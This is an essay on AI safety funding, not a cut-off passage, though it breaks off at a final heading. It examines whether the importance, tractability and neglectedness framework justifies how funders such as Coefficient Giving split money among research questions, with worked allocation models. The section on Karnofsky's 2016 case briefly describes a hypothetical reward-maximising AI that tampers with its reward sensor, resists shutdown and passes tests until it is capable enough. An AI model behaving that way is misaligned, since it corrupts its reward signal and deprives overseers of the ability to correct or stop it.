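# Importance, tractability and neglectedness as a defense of AI safety funding choices

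## The three criteria and the complaint about unfunded questions

The importance, tractability and neglectedness (ITN) framework is used to rank problems by how much good one more dollar or worker would do. It is popular in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reason to look for the most effective ways of helping others. Coefficient Giving is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety research, which aims to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. When it changed its name from Open Philanthropy, it named the three criteria as its basis for comparing causes (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Critics say that some questions about AI risk go unstudied because a few donors disagree with them about what is worth worrying about, and that the three criteria make those donors' beliefs look like a neutral method.

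### What the criteria ask

Lead poisoning is a convenient example, since the donors use it themselves.

Importance is how much good solving the problem would do. Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* (2025) attributes over 1.5 million deaths a year to lead. Neglectedness is how few resources the problem already receives. Before Coefficient Giving opened a dedicated fund in 2024, philanthropists spent some $10–15 million a year on lead, and about a hundred times as much on malaria or tuberculosis, which do similar damage to health. Tractability is what share of the problem a given percentage increase in resources would solve. After a 2019 study found lead in Bangladeshi turmeric, the local authorities acted, and a follow-up study found that blood lead levels had fallen by roughly 30%. Lead therefore seems to do well on all three criteria.

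All three criteria apply to the marginal dollar, meaning the next one spent, rather than the average dollar already spent. Another $10 million would have nearly doubled philanthropic spending on lead. The same sum would increase the world's spending on cancer research, which is over $80 billion a year, by about one part in eight thousand. The money could therefore do more good if spent on lead, even if cancer is the worse disease.

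Even the lead figures are less certain than they look. On the day it published the 1.5 million figure, Coefficient Giving put the death toll at "around 1 million" on another page. The difference would hardly change the conclusion about lead, but many of the problems these donors care about have no death toll to estimate.

The criteria grew out of work at GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities. In an early post, GiveWell guessed that most of the variation in how much good philanthropists do comes from their choice of cause, and that they ask the fewest critical questions when making that choice. GiveWell co-founder Karnofsky (2013) described a search for causes with a strong combination of humanitarian significance, tractability and "room for more philanthropy" in *Refining the Goals of GiveWell Labs*. He expected the answers to involve "judgment calls" and promised to be open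 about them. Cari Tuna worked with him on the search and was about to give away a very large fortune. She told Forbes India that she had spent a year interviewing hundreds of experts, many of whom advised her to fund whatever she felt passionate about. She ignored that advice, reasoning that donors are mostly wealthy and healthy, so following their passions would lead them to miss the people who most need help. The criteria therefore began partly as a check on donors' own preferences, which makes the later complaint against them more pointed.

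80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, then turned the criteria into quantities in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, which Robert Wiblin first published in 2016. The framework calls importance "scale" and tractability "solvability", which it defines as the fraction of a problem we would expect to solve if we doubled the resources going to it. Multiplying the three factors gives the good done per extra unit of resources. But Thing of Things' *Effective Altruism*, a sympathetic introduction, concedes that "very few people actually try to solve the equation".

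The criteria also don't carry equal weight. Over the past decade, Coefficient Giving has come to weigh importance significantly more and tractability, which it finds hard to judge a few years ahead, somewhat less. This shift matters for AI because a donor's beliefs about the future mainly affect their estimate of importance.

### Expected value and subjective probability

Donors to research often pay for work that will probably fail. They compare it with safer projects by expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. 80,000 Hours therefore scores a 10% chance of solving a whole problem the same as a certainty of solving a tenth of it.

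The rule needs probabilities, which a donor can sometimes estimate from past results. Past malaria campaigns, for example, show roughly how many lives more spending would save. But there is no record of how often advanced AI causes a catastrophe, so any number someone gives for it is a subjective probability, meaning a statement of how confident they are. A person's prior is the probability they assign before looking at the evidence under discussion.

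Suppose two donors agree on how bad an AI catastrophe would be, and agree that a research programme would cut the chance of it by a tenth. One donor puts that chance at 10%, so by her estimate the programme removes one percentage point of risk. The other puts it at 0.1%, so by his estimate the programme removes a hundredth of a point. They differ a hundredfold on what the programme is worth, even though they use the same framework, read the same evidence about the programme and calculate correctly.

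### Who pays

Most of the money Coefficient Giving has directed comes from Tuna and her husband, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Their foundation is Good Ventures. Tuna chairs Coefficient Giving, which, according to Forbes India, recommends almost all of the couple's grants. Coefficient Giving's *The story behind our new name* says that for most of its history the organisation operated "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures". It now seeks other donors as well.

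The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises grant rounds for Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype. According to the *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, twelve evaluators worked in three tracks, named Main, Fairness and Freedom. For 2026 the fund expects to distribute $20–40 million, and it passes Tallinn's guidance about his priorities on to applicants.

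The Long-Term Future Fund has made more than 820 small grants to individuals and new projects since 2017. They total just under $35 million, or a little over $40,000 each on average. Its parent organisation, EA Funds, announced in August 2026 that the fund was closing and that a Transformative AI Fund with a new team would do similar work.

Longview Philanthropy is also closing its *Emerging Challenges Fund*, which took money from the general public, because it thinks its strength lies in advising major donors. Its private *Frontier AI Fund* continues. Both closing funds will make a last round of grants in late 2026, according to Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*.

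These funders are less separate than a list of names suggests. Coefficient Giving helped fund Longview's early running costs. In 2023 EA Funds acknowledged that the chair of the Long-Term Future Fund had joined the staff of Open Philanthropy, and said that the two organisations were trying to become more separate. So the critics' phrase "a few donors" is partly justified. But sharing staff and money does not prove that the funders hold the same opinions, and a Fairness track with its own evaluators is at least some sign that Tallinn wants to hear from people outside the usual circle.

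### Undone science

Sociologists called the problem critics describe "undone science" before anyone applied the term to AI. Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues (2010), in *Undone Science*, use it for research that social movements or other civil society groups identify as potentially of broad benefit but that remains unfunded, incomplete or ignored. In a passage quoted in Science for the People's *Science as Social Struggle*, co-author David Hess, who later wrote a book on the subject, calls undone science "a structured absence that emerges from relations of inequality", which show up in what funders treat as important.

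One case in the 2010 article comes from the Great Lakes. Regulators in the United States and Canada tested industrial chlorine compounds one at a time and restricted those they could prove harmful. Greenpeace and a binational advisory commission objected that there were far too many compounds for this to work, and wanted regulators to treat the whole class as suspect. On that view, the missing research was the systematic development of alternatives to chlorine. The regulators did not see this as a gap, because finding alternatives was not part of their job.

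The case helps explain why an unfunded question counts as undone science only if someone has asked for it to be studied. Most possible questions have never been studied, and nearly all of those aren't worth studying. A gap becomes a grievance when a group names it and argues that the answer would help people. Frickel and colleagues allow that important gaps can stay "implicit and unarticulated" until a challenger appears. That is probably true of AI risk as well, but an outsider can't score or test a gap that nobody has put into words.

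Naming a gap does not show that anyone ought to fill it. A movement may consider the missing research worthwhile while a funder considers it a waste of effort. Frickel and colleagues also count demands for *less* research as part of the politics of undone science, for instance where further work in a heavily studied area benefits society less and less. This idea of diminishing returns is very close to what effective altruists mean by neglectedness. AI safety was arguably undone science in 2015, when Open Philanthropy began funding it.

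In the sociological account, elites set the agendas of public and private funders and research is expensive, so knowledge tends to rest on the assumptions and interests of the privileged. This gives the critics some support, but the article calls it "only a tendency", which divided elites, varied funding sources and cheap research can all offset. Its evidence is four studies based mostly on interviews and observation. Three of them are about health and the environment, and the article leaves open whether the pattern holds in other sciences. One of the four found that scientists drop topics on their own because they fear attacks from activist groups, not because they lack money. A neglected question about AI might have a similar cause, which critics who blame the donors have to rule out.

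### The dispute in three moves

Critics say that some questions about AI risk go unstudied because of who pays for the research. EA Funds, itself a funder, partly supports this complaint. It observes that much early-stage funding starts from "a funder's view of what should exist", and the funder then looks for someone to build it. If so, a question that no funder has in mind will be hard to fund, whatever its merits.

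Funders answer that the questions in dispute score lower. A problem can be enormous and neglected and still be a poor choice for funding. 80,000 Hours gives the example of ageing, which lies behind almost two-thirds of the world's ill health but has only a tiny number of institutes working on its causes, partly because many scientists think it is too hard to solve. If one accepts the framework's inputs and low funding follows from them, the neglect is justified. A donor could say the same about algorithmic bias, the tendency of some AI systems to treat groups of people unfairly. He might argue that the harm is real but smaller than extinction, and that other people already fund research on it.

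Critics reply that the scores rest on the funders' own beliefs. In the bias example, the result depends on how likely extinction is, and the donor started with his own estimate. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that the exchange rates in its scoring table, such as the one between healthy years of life and a lower risk of extinction, are "very sensitive to big worldview and value judgements", and it warns that a motivated person could make a problem look more or less pressing by redefining it. It also explains that neglectedness is a good sign only where others neglect the problem for bad reasons, which include not valuing the thing at stake. Disagreeing with the rest of society about what matters therefore raises a problem's score. A donor who cares about something ten times as much as the average person should expect ten times the impact from working on it, "by your lights".

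I do not think funders need to deny that their choices rest on their own beliefs, or that denying it is their best defense. Every rule for allocating research money rests on somebody's beliefs, including rules that leave the choice to professors or parliaments. Funders can claim that the framework splits their belief into separate judgments about importance, tractability and neglectedness, which an opponent can identify and dispute, but this claim holds only as far as they are willing to write those judgments down.

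### Two choices, and three things to say about them

The complaint about unstudied AI questions concerns the choice between questions within AI safety, not the choice of AI safety over a cause such as malaria. Coefficient Giving describes the three criteria as its way of choosing causes. Once it has picked a cause, it looks for the most cost-effective grants, and where the goal is hard to measure, it relies on intermediate goals, qualitative comparison and ranking the candidates. Its example is the risk of bioterrorism, and the risk of AI catastrophe is presumably no easier to measure. A defence of AI safety as a cause therefore does not justify the choice of questions within it, which needs a separate argument.

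The Future of Life Institute's *Optimizing AI Safety Research*, an interview from about 2017 with the Oxford researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt, describes a mathematical model that his colleague Max Dalton built to compare technical safety research with strategic work on politics and institutions. Technical projects suited the model best because they gave clearer feedback. According to the article, research on the ethics of AI strategy might be vital, but its effect is hard to quantify. A funder who relied on such a model could end up favouring whatever is easiest to quantify, even with no objection to the other research.

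A funder might also mean different things by pointing to the criteria. The criteria might explain a choice, meaning that different scores would have sent the money elsewhere. They might justify it, which requires that the inputs were reasonable and that the choice followed from them. Or they might make it legitimate, so that people who disagree with the choice still have reason to accept that this donor was entitled to make it.

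The criteria can easily justify a grant without explaining why it was made, or the reverse. Karnofsky wrote in 2013 that his team had not picked areas to investigate solely by how promising they seemed. It took up research on research methods first, partly because the staff already knew the field. By Coefficient Giving's account, lead exposure did well on all three criteria, which may well justify the spending, but the pooled fund came about after a donor had independently settled on lead exposure and suggested it. A funder could also follow the criteria exactly but start from a wildly mistaken prior, and the criteria would then explain the grant without justifying it.

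Showing that these funding choices are legitimate requires yet another kind of argument. Coefficient Giving says that philanthropy can serve people who lack market power or a political voice, which would surely include future victims of an AI disaster. But those people did not choose the donor who speaks for them, and even an accurate estimate of importance is not a substitute for their consent.

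## What the formula can and cannot justify

The three criteria defend a funding choice only if a donor who followed them exactly could have made the same choice. Working out what that donor would do requires some algebra and an assumption about how quickly the benefit of extra money declines. The answer is more specific than the usual appeals to the criteria, and sometimes inconvenient for funders.

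### Three fractions

80,000 Hours breaks down the good done by an extra dollar like this:

(good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

The fractions are importance, tractability and neglectedness, in that order. "% of problem solved" is on the bottom of the first fraction and the top of the second, so it cancels. "% increase in resources" cancels in the same way between the second and third, leaving good done ÷ extra dollar.

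Solving a hypothetical problem would be worth 1,000 units of good, so each percent solved is worth 10. The world spends $20 million on it, so another $200,000 is a 1% increase. If that increase would solve 0.05% of the problem, then $200,000 buys half a unit of good, and at that rate $1 million buys 2.5.

The equation is true of every problem, whatever the relationship between money and progress, because the units cancel. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty*, a 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the equation "assumption-free" for that reason, but adds that on its own it is uninformative about future work. A donor who multiplies three guesses gets no information beyond the guesses themselves.

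80,000 Hours scores each factor on a scale where two points represent a tenfold difference, so users can add scores instead of multiplying. It is reasonably confident in a ranking when two problems differ by four points or more, which is at least a factor of a hundred. It treats a gap of three points (roughly a factor of thirty) or less as more of a close call. Many disagreements about AI research would fall within that range.

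### Why money already spent matters

To get advice out of the equation, a donor has to make an assumption about returns, usually that importance and tractability stay the same however much people spend. Each doubling of resources then does the same amount of good, so going from $1 million to $2 million achieves as much as going from $100 million to $200 million. Total good rises with the logarithm of spending, and the value of the next dollar is inversely proportional to the amount already spent.

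Neglectedness matters because returns diminish as funding grows. If two problems are equally important and tractable, and one has a hundredth of the other's money, the next dollar does a hundred times as much good on the less funded one. If returns did not diminish, a donor could ignore what others had spent until the problem was nearly solved.

The argument for logarithmic returns on a single problem starts from ignorance about what the solution will cost. Suppose research on a problem achieves nothing until someone solves it, and the solution might cost anything from $10 million to $10 billion. If the true cost is equally likely to fall in each tenfold step of that range, then raising total spending from $100 million to $200 million adds about ten percentage points to the chance of success, as does raising it from $1 billion to $2 billion. In general, raising spending from z₀ to z₁ adds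 ln(z₁/z₀) ÷ ln(y/x) to the chance of success, where x and y are the lowest and highest plausible costs. Each doubling adds less when the cost is more uncertain. If the range covers six tenfold steps rather than three, a doubling adds only five points.

Cotton-Barratt models a whole field as many separate problems whose difficulties span several powers of ten and have little to do with how useful the solutions are. If researchers solve the easiest problems first, each batch takes about ten times the resources of the one before and yields roughly the same benefit. He gets a similar result if researchers know everything and always choose the problem with the most benefit per unit of resources. If they know nothing and work on all the problems at once, returns fall more slowly. In one of his simple models, with 100 problems, doubling the resources from 1,000 to 2,000 units cut the marginal return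 by a factor of about 1.4, compared with 2 under the logarithmic rule.

Cotton-Barratt points out that the number of approved drugs in the United States has risen roughly in a straight line while the resources going into drug research grew exponentially. This suggests logarithmic returns, but he expects the pattern to fail at the start and end of a field. He cites Roland Wagner-Döbler, who compared the number of first-rate contributors to a field with the total number of contributors and found a logarithmic relationship in mature fields and a square-root one in new fields, where returns fall more slowly. Cotton-Barratt is unsure how well a count of contributors measures progress. Still, AI safety is a young field, so logarithmic returns may not describe it well.

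### How to divide a budget

Now give a funder a budget B to divide among several questions. For question i, let xᵢ be the funder's own spending and eᵢ be everyone else's. Let wᵢ be the question's weight, which is the probability of the harm it concerns, times how bad that harm would be, times the tractability of the research. With logarithmic returns, the funder should choose the amounts that maximise

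Σ wᵢ ln(xᵢ + eᵢ), where the xᵢ add up to B and none is negative.

The next dollar spent on question i adds wᵢ ÷ (xᵢ + eᵢ). If that dollar would do more good on one funded question than on another, the funder should move money between them, and should keep doing so until the next dollar is worth the same on every question it funds. Call this common value λ. Then for every funded question

xᵢ + eᵢ = wᵢ ÷ λ.

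Total spending on each funded question, from all sources, should therefore be proportional to its weight. This funder should skip a question only if the first dollar it gave would add no more than λ, which happens when others already spend the question's full share (eᵢ ≥ wᵢ ÷ λ).

For a large funder with logarithmic returns, the criteria favour spreading money across questions rather than putting everything into the top-ranked one. A question with half the weight of another should get half as much money in total. Cotton-Barratt similarly conjectured that researchers who know how useful each solution would be, but not how hard it is to find, should work on all the problems in parallel, with resources in proportion to the benefits.

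Under the rule, a funder who gives a question little should be able to point to its low weight. To justify giving it nothing, the funder needs to show that others have already covered its share or explain why returns on this question are not logarithmic.

### Two questions and $100 million

Suppose a funder has $100 million for two equally tractable questions that nobody else funds. The harm behind each question has a 10% probability, but the stakes are 1 for question A and only 0.1 for question B. A's weight is ten times B's, so B should get one-eleventh of the money, or $9.1 million.

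If the funder thinks the harm behind A has a probability of only 0.4%, B's weight is two and a half times A's, and B should get $71 million. If the probability is 10% again but other people spend $20 million on B, the two questions have $120 million between them, and B's share is $10.9 million. Others already spend more than that, so the funder is right to give B nothing.

| Probability of A's harm | Others' spending on B | B's share of all spending | Funder gives B |
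|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0 | $9.1m | $9.1m |
| 0.4% | $0 | $71.4m | $71.4m |
| 10% | $20m | $10.9m | $0 |
| 0.4% | $20m | $85.7m | $65.7m |

These numbers are illustrative. I chose them to be simple, and they don't describe any actual pair of research questions.

The last row matters for the dispute because funders can agree on what others spend and still disagree about whether B needs more money. Both sides can check the $20 million figure, but whether it is enough depends on the probability of A's harm. In this example, the excuse "other people already fund it" works for a funder who puts that probability at 5% or more, but a funder who puts it lower should still give B something.

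The example shows that funders can apply the criteria and give a question nothing without being biased against it or the people asking it, but critics are right that the result depends mostly on the funder's starting belief. A funder who changed only that belief would move more than $60 million from one question to the other.

A tenfold difference in weight is only two points on the 80,000 Hours scale, and dividing A's probability by 25 lowers its score by 2.8 points. 80,000 Hours would call either gap a close call. Yet in the first row, a tenfold difference gives A 91% of the money. A funder who is unsure of the weights can still apply the rule with average weights, but shouldn't present the resulting split as a finding about the two questions.

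*ITN 201: pitfalls in ITN BOTECs*, a set of informal notes from August 2025 on back-of-the-envelope calculations (BOTECs) with the framework, warns of "conclusion-laundering", in which an author enters an opinion and gets it back as a number, with no new evidence added. According to the notes, the framework is safest for quick comparisons of fairly narrow, well-defined problems of the same kind, such as malaria and diabetes, and should be trusted less as problems become broader or harder to picture. Most questions about advanced AI are much broader or harder to picture than malaria and diabetes.

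### When zero is right even if nobody else pays

The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a funder who followed the rule literally would have to give something to every question that has any weight and no other funding. There are endless such questions, and no sensible funder would try to pay for all of them.

A more realistic version replaces ln(x) with ln(1 + x/c), where c is the dollar value of the head start that existing knowledge gives a question. This c enters the formula exactly as other people's spending did before. If both questions have the same head start, the funder should give B nothing once c passes about $11 million, even though nobody else funds B.

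Start-up costs can lead to the same result. Suppose c is only $1 million, but research on B achieves nothing until someone has paid for a laboratory. If the laboratory were free, the funder would give B about $8.3 million. If it costs more than roughly $12 million, the funder does more good by spending everything on A.

The Global Priorities Project, a research group, describes a similar case, in which one part of a task is of unknown difficulty and another will certainly take 1,000 units of work, so 500 units cannot be enough to finish it. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum gives the example of COVID vaccines. Raising spending from $1 million to $2 million would not have brought an appreciable chance of success, because no vaccine programme could reach billions of people for that price, but raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion would have.

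A funder can justify giving nothing to a completely neglected question, but needs at least a rough figure for the head start or the start-up cost. A critic can then ask whether that figure is believable. Much research on AI policy or ethics needs little more than a salary, and the Long-Term Future Fund's average grant was only a little over $40,000, so large start-up costs are probably not the usual obstacle.

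A funder who has no idea where the threshold lies can't use this argument, because the logarithmic returns came from uncertainty about the cost of solving a problem. A threshold justifies giving nothing only if the funder has good reason to think it is out of reach.

### Can anyone estimate tractability?

Some effective altruists object that nobody can estimate tractability without already knowing how cost-effective the work is. To estimate what share of a problem doubling the resources would solve, a donor has to imagine what the money would pay for and how well it would work. The donor could then divide the benefit by the cost and skip the three fractions.

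A commenter on Thomas Kwa's *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* (2022) writes tractability as the good done by the next dollar, times the money already spent, divided by the good of solving the whole problem. This definition already includes the good done by the next dollar, which is what the donor set out to find.

The best argument for the framework is that many people find it easier to judge three separate quantities than one combined quantity, and to notice when one of them is absurd. A donor may have some idea of how bad an AI catastrophe would be and how many people work on preventing one, but no idea what $1,000 of research would achieve. The framework helps that donor get started. It helps much less when two well-informed people disagree about a particular research programme, because they are disagreeing about how much the research would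 achieve, and any estimate of tractability already assumes an answer to that.

Kwa tries to defend the criterion by showing that tractability varies less than people think. His baseline is a problem that one doubling of resources has a 10% chance of solving. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, to reach the same 10%. Kwa thinks few solvable problems are that hard. He argues that with a thousand times the resources, humanity would have a much better than 10% chance of starting a Mars colony or proving the Riemann hypothesis. A single doubling would completely solve a problem ten times more tractable than the baseline, and such problems are rare. Most problems should therefore lie within a factor of ten of the baseline in either direction, a hundredfold range.

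His argument assumes that returns are logarithmic, that the problem is solvable in principle, and that somebody has a plan for attacking it. Teleportation might not meet the last two assumptions. A funder who leaves a question alone because it is "intractable" is therefore making a strong claim, and should be able to say which assumption fails.

Kwa's range is narrow compared with a 300-fold difference in the size of two causes, which is his own example, but it is wide for choosing between questions within AI safety. If B were a hundred times less tractable than A, it would get about $100,000 of the $100 million, and if it were a hundred times more tractable, it would get $91 million. Both cases are within the range, so even if Kwa is right, a funder still has to estimate the tractability of each question.

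One commenter on Kwa's post counts 20 researchers working 20 hours a week for five years on technical alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), or 100,000 hours, without any consensus on a solution. In the equation, those hours only make the problem less neglected, but they are also some evidence that it is hard. A funder who updates neglectedness but not tractability will therefore be too optimistic.

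Estimating the criteria separately is also unsafe when they are linked. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* describes a box containing one of two puzzles, chosen by a coin flip. One pays $1,000 but has less than a 0.1% chance of being solved, and the other pays $1 and is trivial. The average prize is about $500 and the average chance of success is about one half, so multiplying the averages gives the box a value of about $250, when it is really worth about $1.

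AI risk may well have the same structure, because research may help least in the worlds where AI is most dangerous. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy. If it is hard, the risk of catastrophe is 20% and doubling research removes 1% of it. If it is easy, the risk is 2% and doubling research removes 19% of it. Multiplying the average risk (11%) by the average share removed (10%) gives a reduction of 1.1 percentage points, but averaging the reductions in the two cases gives the correct figure, 0.29. A funder who multiplied the averages would overstate the value of the research almost fourfold, even if they had exaggerated none of the individual estimates. The error would favour exactly the kind of question that funders are accused of favouring.

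### Returns that do not diminish

Some work does not get harder as more of it is done. Kwa's example is a pile of trash in a backyard. Hauling away the second half takes about as much work as the first, so a funder doesn't need to know how much others have already spent. When returns are constant, a funder should put everything into the question where a dollar does the most, even if its lead is small. Increasing returns make the case for concentrating even stronger. If returns on AI safety questions are constant or increasing, the proportional rule fails, and giving B nothing is much easier to defend.

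Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, come close to arguing this for the risk of human extinction or permanent collapse. They measure reliability in "nines", so a system that works 90% of the time has one nine and one that works 99.99% of the time has four. In a simple model of a civilisation facing such a risk, each extra nine cuts the chance of permanent failure tenfold and makes the civilisation last ten times longer on average. They conclude that adding nines "does not suffer steeply diminishing returns".

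A donor pays in dollars, however, so the returns depend on how much each nine costs. If each nine costs ten times as much as the last, the expected lifetime of the civilisation rises in proportion to spending, and returns do not diminish. If each costs a hundred times as much as the last, the expected lifetime rises only with the square root of spending.

If returns follow a square root instead of a logarithm, the best division of money is proportional to the square of each question's weight, so B's share falls from $9.1 million to about $1 million. Wagner-Döbler found square-root returns in new fields, which gives a funder some reason to concentrate money more than the logarithmic rule allows. The reason is modest because his study counted people rather than results, but funders could use this argument more than they do.

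80,000 Hours thinks diminishing returns are the norm. It says increasing returns might occur at very small scales, and expects them to be more common within an organisation than across a whole problem area. This seems plausible for AI safety. A research group of five may well achieve more than five times as much as one person working alone. That is a reason to fund a whole group, but it hardly explains leaving a question with no group at all.

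### Whose spending counts

Measuring neglectedness requires a judgment about which spending to count, although adding up money makes it look like the most objective criterion. 80,000 Hours usually counts only direct effort, meaning work by people consciously trying to solve the problem. It accounts for indirect effort by lowering solvability, reasoning that if most progress on a problem comes from elsewhere, doubling direct effort will speed it up only slightly. Most progress against ageing, for example, probably comes from general biomedical research. Counting indirect effort under neglectedness instead should lead to roughly the same answer, as long as the donor uses one method consistently.

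*ITN 201* describes the error of defining a problem broadly when estimating its importance but narrowly when estimating its neglectedness. For example, someone estimates the enormous importance of improving decisions in the world's key institutions, then counts only the few people who describe their work as "improving institutional decision-making". The problem looks both vast and neglected only because the count leaves out everyone else who makes institutions more sensible.

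The same mistake could reverse the result of the two-question example. Suppose again that others spend $20 million on B, but that AI companies also spend $1 billion on work that helps with A. Total spending is now $1.12 billion and B's share is about $102 million, so the funder should give B about $82 million of its $100 million. If the funder leaves out the company money, it gives B nothing. A critic who thinks companies already have strong commercial reasons to make their systems controllable should use this argument, since it holds even if everything the funder believes about extinction is true. The funder could reply, perhaps correctly, that most of the company money goes to work that does little about A, but it would have to show this.

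Funders can also make the opposite mistake by lumping B with its neighbours. Plenty of people study the social effects of AI, but that does not prove that anyone studies a particular one. *ITN 201* recommends treating a neglected part of a popular area as a separate problem, with its own importance and spending. For instance, mitigating a nuclear winter could be neglected even if nuclear risk as a whole is not. The notes also warn about an "insider's curse", by which people overlook investment from sources they don't know well. A small circle of funders seems especially prone to it.

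Defining a problem too broadly can also inflate its score. Suppose a cause is expanded to include neglected and practically hopeless problems that are a thousand times as important. If Kwa's rule is then used to assume that tractability has fallen by a factor of a hundred at most, the cause looks ten times better, although the next dollar would go to the same place as before. "Preventing AI catastrophe" is broad enough to invite this kind of inflation. The notes suggest defining the problem as whatever the new money could affect, and their author doubts that any amount of technical alignment research could bring the risk from rogue AI close to zero.

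### Work that might do harm

All of this assumes that research does some good. Hendrycks and Mazeika warn that naïve attempts to make AI safer can backfire, mainly by making AI systems more capable. They ask researchers to explain on a form how their project might hasten the dangers it is meant to prevent. AI policy work can backfire too. A commenter on Kwa's post reports that Luke Muehlhauser, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, said almost all the AI governance interventions he looks into are as likely to do harm as good. The remark is second-hand, but if it is even roughly true, it matters more than any of the adjustments so far.

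Suppose a project would do either a certain amount of good or the same amount of harm. If the chance of good is 50%, the project's expected value is zero and it should get no funding, however important and neglected the question is. If the chance of good is 60%, the question's weight falls to a fifth of its original value. In the two-question example, B would then get about $2 million instead of $9.1 million.

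The possibility of causing harm may be the most respectable reason for leaving an important question alone, and the easiest to abuse. Nearly any research on AI could do harm by some route. If work on A is as likely to backfire as work on B, both weights shrink by the same proportion and the division of money doesn't change. A funder who cites possible harm as the reason B gets nothing therefore has to explain why B is more dangerous than the work they do support.

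Not knowing whether work helps or harms can also be a reason to fund research. Another commenter on Kwa's post makes this point about wild animals. It is very hard to tell whether a given intervention helps them, but people have spent so little on finding out that more research might resolve the uncertainty. The same could be true of many questions about AI, except where the research itself would be dangerous, for example if it produced instructions for misuse.

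### One donor or a whole field

The equation describes the next dollar, so it suits an individual with a small sum or a single career to allocate. A large grantmaker's own spending changes how much good the next dollar does. Suppose that others spend $50 million on A and $6 million on B, with A's weight still ten times B's. The next dollar does slightly more good on A, so a donor with $1 million should give it all to A. A funder with $100 million who made this comparison only once would also give everything to A. That would be a mistake, because after the first $10 million, the next dollar does as much good on B as on A. The best division of the $100 million gives B about $8 million.

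A hundred small donors can make the same mistake as one large funder if they all follow the same ranking. 80,000 Hours accepts that a large group should usually spread out over several problems. It recommends that people who coordinate ask what the ideal allocation would be and in which direction the present one should move. A funder that supplies much of a field's money should ask this too, and knowing that B scores lower than A doesn't answer it.

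Neglectedness is also easy to overweight because it is the easiest criterion to measure. A donor can look up budgets or count researchers, whereas scoring solvability means predicting what future work will achieve, which 80,000 Hours usually finds harder than scoring either of the other two factors. Hendrycks and Mazeika's table of twelve AI safety problems, which they call a rough sketch, may show the effect. Nine of the problems get the top mark for importance and the other three get the middle mark, while the marks for neglectedness use the whole scale. Adding up the marks would therefore produce a ranking that depended more on how crowded each problem was in 2022 than on how important it was.

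## How funders stated their reasons

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, decided to make the risks of advanced AI a major priority. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky defended the decision under a separate heading for each criterion. He rated the cause extremely high on importance, high on neglectedness and reasonable on tractability. The organisation was mostly risking senior staff time, which was scarcer than money at that point, and he promised a formal review in about a year.

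### At least 10%, or at least 1%

The argument for importance starts from transformative AI, meaning AI that brings about a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky estimated the chance of it arriving within 20 years as "at least 10% with moderate robustness, and at least 1% with high robustness". That is, he was fairly confident that the chance was no lower than 10% and very confident that it was no lower than 1%. This is a subjective probability, and he called his view "highly debatable".

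The figures concern only whether transformative AI arrives, and Karnofsky gave no number for how likely it is to go badly. He doubted that a catastrophic accident was very likely, since he expected people to take precautions, but thought it might be likely enough to matter a great deal given the stakes. He had met very large differences of opinion on this and could imagine changing his own mind within a year or so.

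An estimate of importance needs both the probability that transformative AI arrives and the probability that it then causes a catastrophe. Suppose these are 10% and 5%. The risk over 20 years is 0.5%. If they are 1% and 0.5%, the risk is 0.005%, a hundred times lower. These numbers are invented, but both pairs fit what Karnofsky wrote. The two risks are four points apart on the 80,000 Hours scale.

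Karnofsky thought his conclusion would hold anyway, because the stakes exceeded those of anything in Open Philanthropy's work on US policy by more than enough to make up for a 10% chance of being relevant within 20 years. He did not work through the 1% case, but he said that if the chance were negligible, AI would still be a focus area, with a lower priority that year.

### A survey, 25 conversations and an echo chamber

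The staff had surveyed the field's researchers, funders and institutions to judge neglectedness. They found that AI research was large and well funded, but only a few organisations focused on the risks, most of them connected to effective altruism. Elon Musk had supplied most of the money for the Future of Life Institute's grants on safe AI, but was now concentrating on OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory. Karnofsky knew of no other private funder on that scale. Neglectedness is the best-supported part of his case, because an outsider could repeat the survey. However, he gave no total for existing spending, so a reader can't work out how large an increase another million dollars would be. He also admitted that AI laboratories might pursue every useful approach themselves.

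Tractability had long been his "biggest reservation". He had thought that transformative AI might be more than a century away, and that work on such a distant technology could easily be futile. He changed his mind partly because he now took the 20-year scenario seriously and partly because researchers had shown him technical problems that people could already study. In one, a system that learns by maximising a reward signal might tamper with the sensor that reports the reward, then try to avoid being shut down. It might pass every test until it was capable enough to do this.

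Karnofsky also argued that grants could be useful even if the research failed, because they would increase the number of people thinking about the risks. This makes tractability a very easy test to pass, because almost any competent grant adds people to a field, whether or not they solve anything. He concluded that there was enough potential to make the cause a high priority, given its importance and neglectedness. He was treating tractability as a minimum standard, whereas in the formula a cause that is half as tractable is worth half as much.

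Open Philanthropy had also sought out AI researchers it did not know well, especially sceptics. It requested 35 conversations and had 25, about three-quarters of them with tenure-track academics or senior researchers at private laboratories. Karnofsky reported fewer strong sceptics than he expected and a good deal of general support, which made the staff slightly more positive about the cause. But most of these researchers had not thought much about the risks, and a few prominent people who he suspected were highly sceptical declined to talk, so the ten conversations that did not take place could have changed his findings. The 25 that did were confidential, so outsiders cannot check his summary of them.

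Karnofsky listed two reservations. He had not been able to share all the important inputs to his thinking about timing, and he saw a risk that the staff were in an "echo chamber", with their closest technical advisers and the effective altruism community reinforcing their belief in the cause. In the same post, he counted Open Philanthropy's good connections in that community as a reason it was well placed to work on AI. Both points could be true, since the people who had thought most about the risks were also likely to worry most about them. But this means that much of the advice on importance came from the same small circle as the organisations that stood to receive grants.

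### Why jobs and inequality ranked lower

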